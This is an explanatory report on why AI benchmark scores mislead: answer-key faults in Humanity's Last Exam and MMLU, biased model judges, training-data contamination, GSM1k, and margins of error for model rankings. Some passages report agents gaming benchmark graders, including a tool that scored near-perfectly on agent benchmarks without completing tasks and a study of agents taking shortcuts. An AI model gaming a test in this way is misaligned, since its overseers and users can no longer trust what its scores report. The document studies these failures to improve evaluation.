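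Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, tried to check and repair the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, several models attempted it eight times, and in-house experts made the decision. The team passed 668 questions unchanged. For those that looked repairable, two more groups of experts independently proposed corrections, which produced another 1,143 usable questions. The team could not settle the remaining 689. Nearly three-quarters of the exam therefore did not pass unchanged, but not all of those questions had wrong answers, since some repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score. The team attempted repairs only in fields where it thought it could verify the result, so it left most of the doubtful questions in engineering and the humanities unresolved.

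### Points for the wrong reasons

A correct key does not guarantee that the right answer shows the ability. Multiple-choice questions can give the answer away. One HLE question asked what adult snakeflies, a kind of insect, have been recorded eating. Five of the seven options included a plant or insect with a New Zealand name, and the question's author explained that nobody had ever found a snakefly in New Zealand. Anyone who knew that could discard those five and guess between nectar and fungus. (The key said nectar, but FutureHouse could find no good source for it.)

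Models score higher on HLE's multiple-choice questions than on those that require an exact answer. Clues may explain some of the difference, and so may luck, since a random choice among five options is right a fifth of the time. But the two groups contain different questions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the format.

Exact answers carry the opposite risk, because a scoring program may reject a correct answer over its formatting. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming task whose checker fails any program that prints the right content but leaves out an invisible line break at the end.

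For their audit, the broadest so far, they collected 168 benchmarks, some from the release reports of five recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and the rest from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. An AI agent running on Opus 4.7 read the instructions, files and scoring rules for 34,285 tasks. It reported major faults, which make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%.

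Human reviewers checked 56 of the major faults the agent reported and found 73% of the reports fully right and 91% at least partly right. If those rates held for all the reports, the true share of tasks with major faults would be roughly 19% to 23%. The agent also misses faults. It clearly identified 14 of the 21 task problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently set out to fix.

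The rate of major faults varied by field, from 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding to 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety. Mathematics questions usually have a numerical answer that a program can check, and most of their faults are in the wording. Safety tasks often need elaborate grading, and about half of their faults are in the grading.

Grading is also a weak point in agent benchmarks, which give a model a job to do on a computer and check the outcome. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) reports that a program that did nothing outscored OpenAI's o3-mini on one of these benchmarks, TAU-bench. *AgentSuite*, another automated audit, traces many such errors to mismatches between connected parts of a task, such as the user's request and the tools.

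*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited ten popular agent benchmarks with a tool called BenchJack. The tool could get a near-perfect score on nine of them without completing a single task. Repeated repairs to four benchmarks with sounder designs cut the share of tasks that could be exploited this way from nearly all to under 10%. A high score on an unrepaired benchmark is weak evidence until someone has checked what the model did.

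### Whether corrections change the ranking

An error that takes the same point from every model lowers their scores but doesn't change their ranking. The ranking changes when errors affect some models more than others, most easily when their scores are already close. Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the text-only part of HLE before and after their repairs, and reported full scores for the seven in the table. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer they changed.

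| Model | All questions, original (%) | All questions, corrected (%) | Changed questions, original (%) | Changed questions, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
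| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Each of the seven models gained about 8 to 12 points on the full set, and none overtook another. This fits Hardt's view that rankings can hold even when the scores are wrong. On the changed questions alone, however, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

The evidence from MMLU is weaker than it first appears. Gema and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in virology once they dropped the faulty questions, but 16th was its place among all models on a public leaderboard, while first was its place among only ten. Among those ten, the published scores put it eighth before the change and in a four-way tie for first afterwards. Only 43 of the 100 virology questions were sound, so the gap between the ten models' highest score (93%) and lowest (86%) is three questions.

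Faulty questions can't explain another reported change. GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91% to 43%, and removing faulty questions could lower it that much only if more than three-quarters of the questions were faulty. Something else must have differed between the two measurements, perhaps how the researchers collected or read the answers.

Corrections made more difference in programming. Kang reports that fixing bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that OpenAI has since stopped using, changed 24% of the rankings. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues found that removing the tasks their agent had flagged raised average performance by about 10% on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 and shifted rankings. For this analysis the agent had seen records of the models' attempts, which could have biased it toward flagging tasks that models failed, but the team reports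 a test meant to rule this out. Corrections seem unlikely to overturn a large lead, but the newest models are often only a few points apart.

### Grading by another model

According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers began using language models to grade open-ended answers because human grading could not keep up with large leaderboards and constant testing during training. The grading model, usually called the judge, receives an answer x and context C, such as the question and a marking scheme, and returns a verdict ŷ = J(x, C). The verdict might be pass or fail, or a choice between two answers.

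How hard it is to judge answers depends on the context. On HLE, the judge, o3-mini, is given the official answer and mainly has to match equivalent forms, such as 0.5 and 1/2. Judging legal advice may require knowledge of the law.

Judges have biases besides favouring their own answers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, cite research showing that judges prefer long answers and lists, whatever their quality. The order in which a judge sees two answers can also affect its choice. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that small changes to a judge's instructions can alter its verdicts, and that most evaluations either treat the verdicts as the truth or apply only rough corrections.

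Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can rank models in the wrong order even if it usually agrees with human experts, a fact researchers often cite in a judge's defense. Suppose a judge can correctly answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model A answers the same 80 correctly plus 5 more, and model B answers the same 80 plus 15 more, so their true scores are 85 and 95. The judge then marks both models, using its own answers as the key. It agrees with A on the 80 questions that both got right and the 15 that both got wrong, so A scores 95. It agrees with B on the same 80 and on only 5 that both got wrong, so B scores 85. B ranks lower because it correctly answers more of the questions that the judge gets wrong.

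Real judges can scramble a ranking, though they don't usually reverse it completely. When Dorner and colleagues replaced MMLU's answer key with the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of the questions right, the order of the top ten models changed considerably. In the worst case, a judge that is right 85% of the time can reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. To rank models two points apart, it would need to be right 99% of the time.

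Statisticians have a method for correcting the judge's bias. The judge marks all the answers, people mark a small random sample, and the researchers use the sample to estimate the bias and subtract it. If the judge passes 80% of all answers, but passes 78% of the sample while people pass only 70% of it, its pass rate is 8 points too high and the corrected score is 72%. This removes the bias, but leaves open how many human marks the method saves.

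The answer depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's marks and the true marks on individual answers. Dorner and colleagues proved that, with the best correction of this type, each human mark is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) human marks without a judge. They also proved that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge agrees with the truth at least 50% of the time but at a rate no higher than the model's own score. In that case each human mark is worth at most two without a judge, so the judge saves at most half of the human work, however many answers it marks.

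Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and researchers would need 1,000 human marks to measure it precisely enough without a judge. They use a judge whose marks are also right 90% of the time. If, in every 1,000 answers, the judge fails 50 of the 900 correct ones and passes 50 of the 100 wrong ones, ρ is about 0.44. Each human mark is then worth about 1.25 marks without a judge, so the researchers still need about 800. A judge that caught all 100 wrong answers but failed 100 correct ones would reduce the number to about 560. High agreement helps so little because even a useless judge that passed every answer would be right 90% of the time.

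In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot conversation, the possible saving stayed below half except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The limit is also higher when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the saving can reach three-quarters. The limit probably doesn't apply to HLE's grading, because comparing an answer with a key is much easier than solving the problem. A judge has no such advantage when it must decide without a key whether a new model's legal argument is sound.

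### Which faults get harder to fix

Most of MMLU's faults need only ordinary quality control. A missing option is easy to see, and a corrected key stays correct however good models become. *JFinBench* (2026), a Japanese finance benchmark, used human reviewers to check questions extracted from exam papers. They caught cases where the software had turned conditions in the question into answer options, much like the errors in MMLU's chemistry questions. Models' answers can also help identify suspicious keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys in a high-school exam, while most of the other questions were hard or depended on an image. Strict answer formats and loopholes in scoring programs take more work, but programmers can test for them too.

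Expert questions get harder to check as models improve. When a model disagrees with the answer key on a school arithmetic problem, a teacher can work out which is right in a minute. On HLE, this can take several specialists, and even they could not resolve 689 questions. The questions that the best models still get wrong are the ones the fewest people can verify, and filtering for difficulty concentrates errors among them.

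AI can do some of this checking, because confirming a fault is often easier than finding it. Zhai and colleagues describe an HLE question whose official answer was a general formula in advanced geometry. Working out the first few cases showed that the formula was wrong. In the team's published prompts, models also propose corrections and choose among them, although the team says that experts made the final decisions. But if models influence the answer key, it may drift towards the answers they already give, and the benchmark will then miss mistakes that they share.

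Open-ended answers are even harder to grade, and replacing the model judge with people doesn't necessarily help. Dorner and colleagues point out that their result applies to any grader less accurate than the model being graded, including a badly instructed person. As models improve, fewer people can provide the marks needed to correct the judge's scores.

Most of these errors can be explained without a commercial motive. MMLU's seem to come from hurried students and clumsy software. HLE's have more to do with its purpose, because its organisers wanted a test that the best models would fail and paid for questions that met that condition. A test of whether a model can do school chemistry doesn't need that condition and can keep the easy questions. A benchmark meant to rank the newest models needs questions that those models get wrong, so its makers have to pay for much more checking.

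## Test material in the training data

Even a benchmark with a perfect answer key gives a misleading score if the model has learned from the test questions. Developers train language models on trillions of words, many of them copied from the web, and most benchmarks are on the web too. A test can also influence training even when none of its questions are in the training data.

### Four routes from test to training

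The simplest way for test material to enter the training data is as exact copies. People post benchmark questions and solutions in forums and on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and developers collect those pages as training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that new benchmarks spread this way quickly. A developer could also cheat by adding the questions on purpose, but an accident can have the same effect. The team behind Olmo 3, a model with public training data, tried to filter out benchmark questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports that at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in one of the model's training sets. Outsiders could spot the mistake only because the data was public, and the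 Olmo team has since fixed it.

A model can learn the solution to a test problem from training data in which the problem is worded differently. One problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Plenty of programmers have written that function without seeing MBPP, and a model can learn the answer from their code. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one matching example in Olmo 3's training data for every MBPP problem, and for 75.9% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming contest site. They used a broad definition of a match, which included training examples that pose a more general version of the problem. A dishonest developer could reword test questions to get them past a filter, but the team thinks the matches it found are probably accidental.

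A developer can also train on tasks similar to those in the test, as the *TinyGSM* researchers openly did with problems in GSM8K's style. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" and don't consider it malpractice (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2024). A company that wants its chatbot to do school maths has good reason to train it on such problems.

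The last route is repeated selection, in which developers make many versions of a model and keep the ones that score best. Google and Meta, for example, chose the mix of training data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking benchmark results. Suppose a developer has 20 equally good versions, each of which would get 70% on an endless supply of questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, luck alone would typically lift the best version's score to about 73%, if the versions' scores vary independently. The developer keeps that version and reports its score. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts, points out that this leak bypasses the data, so it can happen even with a hidden test.

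None of the four routes requires bad faith; only planting or disguising test questions does. Similar training and repeated selection do require someone who wants a higher score, even if that person is honest. These two routes therefore, more than accidental copying, fit the view that competition spoils benchmarks.

### How much a leak adds

A simple formula shows what leaked questions do to a score:

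observed score = (1 − c)p + cm

Here c is the share of questions that leaked, p is the model's accuracy on fresh questions, and m is its accuracy on the leaked ones. If c is 0.20, p is 0.60, and m is 0.95, the score is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.67. The leak adds seven percentage points, enough to put this model above an uncontaminated model that scores 0.65.

The inflation is c(m − p), which shrinks as the model improves. With the same leak, a model that gets 93% of fresh questions right gains less than half a point, so a strong model may show no inflation even if many questions leaked. Researchers also can't infer the size of the leak from the size of the inflation, because the same seven-point gain could occur if half the questions leaked and the model got 74% of those right.

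The formula assumes that leaked questions are as hard as the others and that learning them doesn't help a model answer the rest. The second assumption is doubtful.

### Looking for leaks

The oldest method is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the test. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 looked for shared runs of 13 words, and its filter for GPT-4 looked for shared strings of 50 characters. Such searches catch plain copies but few paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues applied these two filters, others from Anthropic and the Olmo team, and several standard methods to the matches they had found. Together, these caught 10.9% of the CodeForces matches and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. Searching for overlap can also raise false alarms, because a benchmark that quotes Wikipedia will match Wikipedia.

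Newer searches look for similar meaning. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which describes a search tool that tolerates changed words, lists contaminated questions that exact search missed. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including GSM8K's, to find exact matches, near copies and shared meaning. That is practical for 1,535 tasks, but Spiesberger and colleagues had the resources to search only 1% of the text from Olmo 3's main training stage. Outsiders can't search at all when a company keeps its training data secret.

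Researchers who cannot inspect a model's training data can still test the model for memorisation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular mathematics benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the problems despite seeing only part of each. The figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released after Qwen2.5, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. This is strong evidence of memorisation, but the method does not detect when a model has learned from a question it cannot recite.

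*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tests for contamination using the order of a benchmark's questions. The test assumes that the published file lists them in an arbitrary order. A model that wasn't trained on the file is then no more likely to give the highest probability to that order than to any other, while a model that memorised the file may find the published order more probable. The test compares the probability the model gives the published order with the probabilities it gives random shuffles. If the published order is more probable than all of 99 shuffles, the chance of this happening without contamination is 1%. Few other methods can limit the rate of false positives, but the guarantee fails if the order wasn't arbitrary, for example because the questions are numbered.

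Oren and colleagues checked what the order test misses by training a small model on data with planted test sets. The test detected every set that appeared ten or more times but none of the three that appeared once. It also misses paraphrases and copies in a different order. When they audited four public models, they found little sign of widespread copying, and no evidence that GSM8K was in the training data of Mistral 7B. In the next experiment, models from Mistral, the company that made Mistral 7B, still tended to do worse on new problems like GSM8K's than on GSM8K itself.

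Other detectors look for unusual confidence on individual questions. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evidence that these signals are weak in modern models. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues deliberately contaminated models that reason at length, and most detectors then did little better than guessing.

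### The GSM1k experiment

Researchers can write new questions and compare a model's scores on the old and new ones, which lets them test for a leak without having to find it. A team at Scale AI did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). Human writers, who were not allowed to use chatbots, produced 2,108 problems modelled on GSM8K's. A second person solved each one, as with GSM8K. After a further audit and a selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers, 1,205 problems remained, which the team called GSM1k.

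The comparison only works if GSM8K and GSM1k are equally hard. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k identified the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models that predate GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets.

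The table shows how scores changed from GSM8K to GSM1k. A minus sign means that a model did worse on the new problems.

| Model family | Models tested | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Yi (01.AI) | 2 | −8.0 to −3.5 |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 6 | −6.3 to −1.1 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 4 | −6.2 to −1.1 |
| Mistral | 10 | −3.5 to +0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 4 | −0.9 to +1.2 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 4 | −0.9 to +2.2 |
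| Gemini (Google) | 4 | −0.6 to +3.8 |

Scores for the leading models of the time barely dropped. GPT-4o went from 93.1% to 92.9%, and Claude 3 Opus did slightly better on the new problems. But one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 3.5 points instead of 0.5 when the prompt contained different worked examples.

Either the leading developers were more careful about contamination, or their models were good enough to solve the new problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because the only Mistral model without a drop was the largest, and Mistral is unlikely to have protected just that one. The formula also supports this explanation, since a leak adds little when p is already high. But strength can't explain everything, because a version of Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium scored 86.9% on GSM8K, slightly more than Mistral Large, and still lost 4.4 points on the new problems.

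Copying can't explain all of the drops either. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned GSM8K's text a higher probability, a possible sign of memorisation, but the link was modest. One model trained with synthetic maths data dropped by 7.2 points, though it didn't assign the text an especially high probability. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their public training data, but their scores hardly dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had trained on similar problems or picked model versions by their GSM8K scores.

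The GSM1k results cast doubt on some companies' published scores, but they are fairly encouraging about the models' abilities. Even Phi-2, which scored 6.3 points lower on the new problems, solved half of them, so it had learned some arithmetic reasoning as well as some of the test.

### Practice that carries over to unseen questions

Testing a model on fresh questions can expose memorised answers, but it may not reveal whether the model has trained on similar questions. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, then tested it on the original puzzles from both halves. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86–88%, and it rose as much on the unseen half as on the other. Accuracy did not rise on True Detective, another set of mysteries, but this is weak evidence that the skill failed to transfer, because Olmo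 3 does little better than guess there.

In a more realistic mixture, the team put four reworded versions of each puzzle from one half among 10,000 training examples. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than they did after training without the puzzles. The mixture was still somewhat unrealistic, because the reworded puzzles made up 5% of it and the models went through it ten times. The effect also varied by benchmark. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles didn't help. Reworded MBPP exercises also improved results on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, and that improvement looks more like ordinary learning.

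In the MuSR case, p went up, although the formula assumes it doesn't. A held-out set written in the same style would have shown the same gain, so it would not have revealed the problem. GSM1k has this weakness because its writers imitated GSM8K as closely as they could.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much this kind of practice distorts comparisons. They tested 56 models on MMLU and GSM8K and asked whether newer models did better than older ones that had used the same amount of computing power in training. Their statistical model was

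A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power, cₑ is the point at which models start to beat guessing, α is how fast accuracy then rises, and r is the accuracy of a guess. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data, which means they gave each one a short period of extra training on one kind of task. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 maths problems. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones much less. Afterwards, the newer models' advantage was small and no longer statistically significant.

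Fine-tuning may just have happened to suit older models, so the team also created the advantage artificially by fine-tuning copies of those models. The copies gained a lead over the originals similar to the newer models' lead. Further fine-tuning of both the copies and the originals removed that lead.

Another experiment makes leaked answers an unlikely explanation for the advantage on MMLU. Newer models had no clear advantage on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, when researchers took the answer text to which a model gave the highest probability as its choice. The advantage appeared when the researchers listed the options as A to D, as MMLU does, and disappeared on MMLU when they removed the lettered options. The newer models had mostly become better at multiple-choice tests and did not clearly know more.

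Equal practice also changed the rankings. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, and by as many as 21, and by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU. Before the practice, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than two older families, Llama 2 and Pythia. Afterwards, all three did about as well as the computing power used to train them predicted. Some abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly at a certain size also appeared in smaller models. Without practice, models had to be roughly the size of Pythia 6.9B, which has 6.9 billion parameters, to beat guessing on MMLU. After 64,000 practice examples, models the size of Pythia 410M, which has 410 million, could do it.

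These results support Hardt's warning that chatbot rankings, unlike ImageNet's, can partly reflect how well each developer prepared its model for the test.

A follow-up tried equal practice on a larger scale. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. Without practice, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time on average. With practice, they agreed about 88% of the time. (The paper reports these as rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.76.)

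Equal practice is a good way to choose a model for further training, but most chatbot users want to know how well a model works as released. If a new model handles multiple-choice questions well because its developer trained it to, they still benefit. The method also needs a lot of practice material and computing power, and it only works on models that outsiders can train. This makes the leading commercial chatbots, whose rankings attract the most attention, the hardest to test. The follow-up considered only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and no model in it had more than 14 billion parameters.

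### Hidden, renewed and generated questions

The other repairs try to keep the questions away from developers or replace them before they spread. Each gives something up.

| Repair | Openness | Comparability over time | Trust in the keeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions | Outsiders can't check the questions | Good while they stay secret | High: the keeper must not leak them |
| Regularly renewed questions | Good once an edition is public | Weak: editions differ in difficulty | Moderate: each edition must stay secret until use |
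| Generated questions | Good: anyone can inspect the generator | Good if the generator stays the same | Low |
| Private testing by an outside body | Poor: readers may see only the scores | Good if the tester repeats the same test | Very high: readers can't check the questions or the grading |

Keeping test questions private makes errors in the answer key harder to find. Outsiders found many of the errors in MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions. The GSM1k team kept its problems private but tried to limit this drawback by promising to publish them by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%.

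Secrecy is also imperfect, because a tester has to show the questions to the model. For commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k through the companies' online services. They believed companies don't usually train on such material, but held back a few extra problems in case they were wrong. Developers who receive a score for every version of a model can also pick the version that happens to suit the hidden questions, so whoever keeps the questions needs to limit how often developers can submit models.

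Using new questions works well against copies of old ones in the training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 20% of the problems from the 2024 AIME exam but none from 2025. But this comparison uses only 30 problems a year, so each is worth more than three percentage points, and a lower score may just mean that the exam was harder that year. New questions also cost money. Scale AI paid its workers about $180,000 to produce and check GSM1k, or roughly $150 for each grade-school problem in the final set. Questions that only specialists can answer would cost more.

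Web search shortens the useful life of each edition of a benchmark. A model that can browse may find the answers during the test, even if they appeared after its training ended. Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* cites research in which some models' scores fell by 15% after the researchers blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks. Testers can block such sites, but then they are no longer testing the product people use.

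Programs can generate nearly unlimited test questions with little effort. Wu and colleagues wrote one that produces random arithmetic expressions of any length, and used it to check other researchers' strange finding that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500 even when its training rewarded answers at random. On the new arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced reliable gains. This suggests that the random rewards had helped the model recall MATH-500, which had leaked into its training data, and that the leak had misled researchers about how training works.

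However, a generator can produce only the kinds of question its programmer thought of. Changing the numbers in the problem about Beth's cookies changes the answer, but it can't produce a problem about train timetables. A developer with a copy of the generator can also train a model on an unlimited number of questions of the same kind.

An outside body that tests models privately can prevent much of this, if it can run them without letting the developer record the questions. Readers then have to trust its competence and independence, which is harder when a developer pays for the test, as OpenAI did for FrontierMath while having access to many of its problems. Even an independent tester can't stop a company from training on thousands of questions like the hidden ones. Varying the kinds of question as well as the wording can make such training less useful, but it also makes results harder to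 compare from year to year.

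## Comparing models: margins of error and rankings

Suppose a benchmark has a correct answer key and no model has seen its questions before. If one chatbot scores 77% and another scores 74%, the first may not be better, because another set of equally good questions might have favoured the second. The gap therefore needs a margin of error.

### Luck in the choice of questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an endless pool of similar ones. A model's true score is the share of the whole pool it would get right, and its benchmark score is an estimate of that share. The standard error is roughly the typical distance between the two. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the formula is

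SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the model's accuracy and n is the number of questions. On a benchmark of 500 questions, the model that scored 74% has a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26/500), or about 2.0 percentage points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on each side contains the true score in about 95% of such tests. For this model it runs from about 70% to 78%.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. A score of 80% on the 30 questions of one year's AIME exam has a standard error of about 7 points, while a score of 90% on MMLU's 14,042 questions has a standard error of only a quarter of a point. That precision can mislead, because the standard error accounts only for chance in which questions were selected. Roughly 6.5% of MMLU's questions are faulty, which can distort a score by much more than a quarter of a point, and leaked answers don't widen the margin of error.

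The formula also assumes a pool of questions to draw from, so a margin of error means little for an ability as loosely defined as "language understanding".

### Two models, the same questions

The crudest way to compare two models is to treat their scores as independent. The standard error of the gap is then √(2.0² + 1.9²), or about 2.8 points. The 95% range for the 3-point gap runs from about −2 to +8, so the lower-scoring model could be the better one.

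This calculation wastes information, because both models answered the same 500 questions. Say both were right on 355 of them and both were wrong on 100. The better model alone was right on 30, and the other alone on 15. Only those 45 questions separate the two. The paired standard error depends on how much the models differ from question to question:

paired SE = √((d − g²)/n)

Here d is the share of questions on which exactly one model was right (45/500, or 0.09) and g is the gap (0.03). The result is about 1.3 points, half the earlier figure. The range for the gap is now 0.4 to 5.6 points, which is reasonable evidence that the first model is better at this kind of question.

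Pairing helps because most questions that are hard for one model are also hard for the other. If the sample happened to include many hard questions, both scores would fall and the gap between them would barely change. If the models' results were independent, one model would be right and the other wrong on about 185 questions instead of 45, and pairing would gain nothing. Miller expects even unrelated models' results to be somewhat correlated, and so recommends the paired calculation wherever practical. Outsiders can do this calculation only if the tester publishes results for each question, or at least the correlation between the two models' results.

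Even with the paired test, a benchmark like this one would detect a true gap of 3 points only about 60% of the time. A leaderboard also makes many comparisons at once. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, and about two of those pairs would show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level by chance.

### Grouped questions and repeated runs

The formulas so far treat every question as independent evidence, but questions are often related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that accounts for how closely results within a group move together. For Anthropic's models, the correction raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points. By that measure, the 9,622 questions gave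 as much information as about 1,030 independent ones.

MGSM has 2,500 maths questions in 250 groups, each containing the same question in several languages. The error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, it rose by about 10%. Miller concluded that the margins Meta reported for Llama 3 on reading tests were probably too narrow.

Chatbots also vary from run to run. If a model answers each question K times and the tester averages the results, then

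variance of the score = (V + R/K)/n

V is the variation between questions in how likely the model is to answer correctly, and R is the average randomness in its answers to a single question. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and more runs reduce only the part of the variance that comes from R. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, which makes R twice as large as V. With 500 questions, the standard error would be 2.2 points after one run and 1.6 after four, and it could not fall below 1.3 with any number of runs. A tester who treated four runs as 2,000 separate questions would report 1.1, which is below that minimum.

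Testers can also turn down a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its output is. Miller advises against this. A model that picks the right option 60% of the time would then always pick it, and one that picks it 40% of the time never would. This removes the randomness between runs but increases the differences between questions. It can also change the average score, which rises from 67% to 75% in another of Miller's examples even though the model itself is the same. A better method for multiple-choice tests is to use the probability the model gives to the right option as the score.

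Benchmark designers can use the same calculations to find how many questions they need. In Miller's example, a benchmark needs about 970 questions to detect a 3-point gap 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, assuming no randomness in the answers. With one random answer per question, his formula gives nearly 3,900. On a test of 198 questions, the smallest reliably detectable gap is about 13 points with one run per model and 7.5 points with ten.

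These repairs take little effort and use long-established statistical methods, so their rarity looks more like neglect than an inherent flaw in benchmarks. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmark papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Still, a company has little reason to publish a margin of error that is larger than its model's lead.

### Hardt's case for rankings

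A margin of error, however small, applies only to questions from the same pool. A slightly different pool can produce very different scores. This is why, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems introducing his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt calls model rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase that Quanta Magazine used in an October 2026 article on his book. Statistics textbooks tell researchers to restrict access to test data, because anyone who keeps checking results against it will end up fitting its quirks. Machine learning researchers published their test sets online and competed on them for years, yet the methods that won proved useful elsewhere. Hardt argues that this worked because the ranking of the models was robust even though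 their scores were fragile.

Random errors in an answer key can make scores wrong without changing which model is ahead. Suppose 20% of the answers in a four-option test are replaced by random ones. On average, a model's score s becomes 0.8s + 0.05, where the 0.05 comes from matching a quarter of the random answers. A score of 77% becomes 66.6%, and 74% becomes 64.2%. Both scores are now about 10 points too low. The better model still leads, but the gap has shrunk from 3 points to 2.4, so it takes more questions to detect.

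Nobody has fully explained why benchmarks should give reliable rankings when researchers reuse them so heavily. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a page on this line of research from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the reason as unclear. The case for rankings rests mostly on experiments.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet

The best-known experiment is the rebuilding of ImageNet's test set, which Freiesleben and Zezulka used to try out their scheme. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new pictures from Flickr, the photo site that ImageNet's makers had used, and chose ones from about the same years as the originals. They hired workers on the same online platform that the makers had used and gave them the original instructions for checking the labels. They then tested dozens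 of existing models on 10,000 of the new pictures. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Original test (%) | New test (%) | Original place | New place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 65 | 65 |

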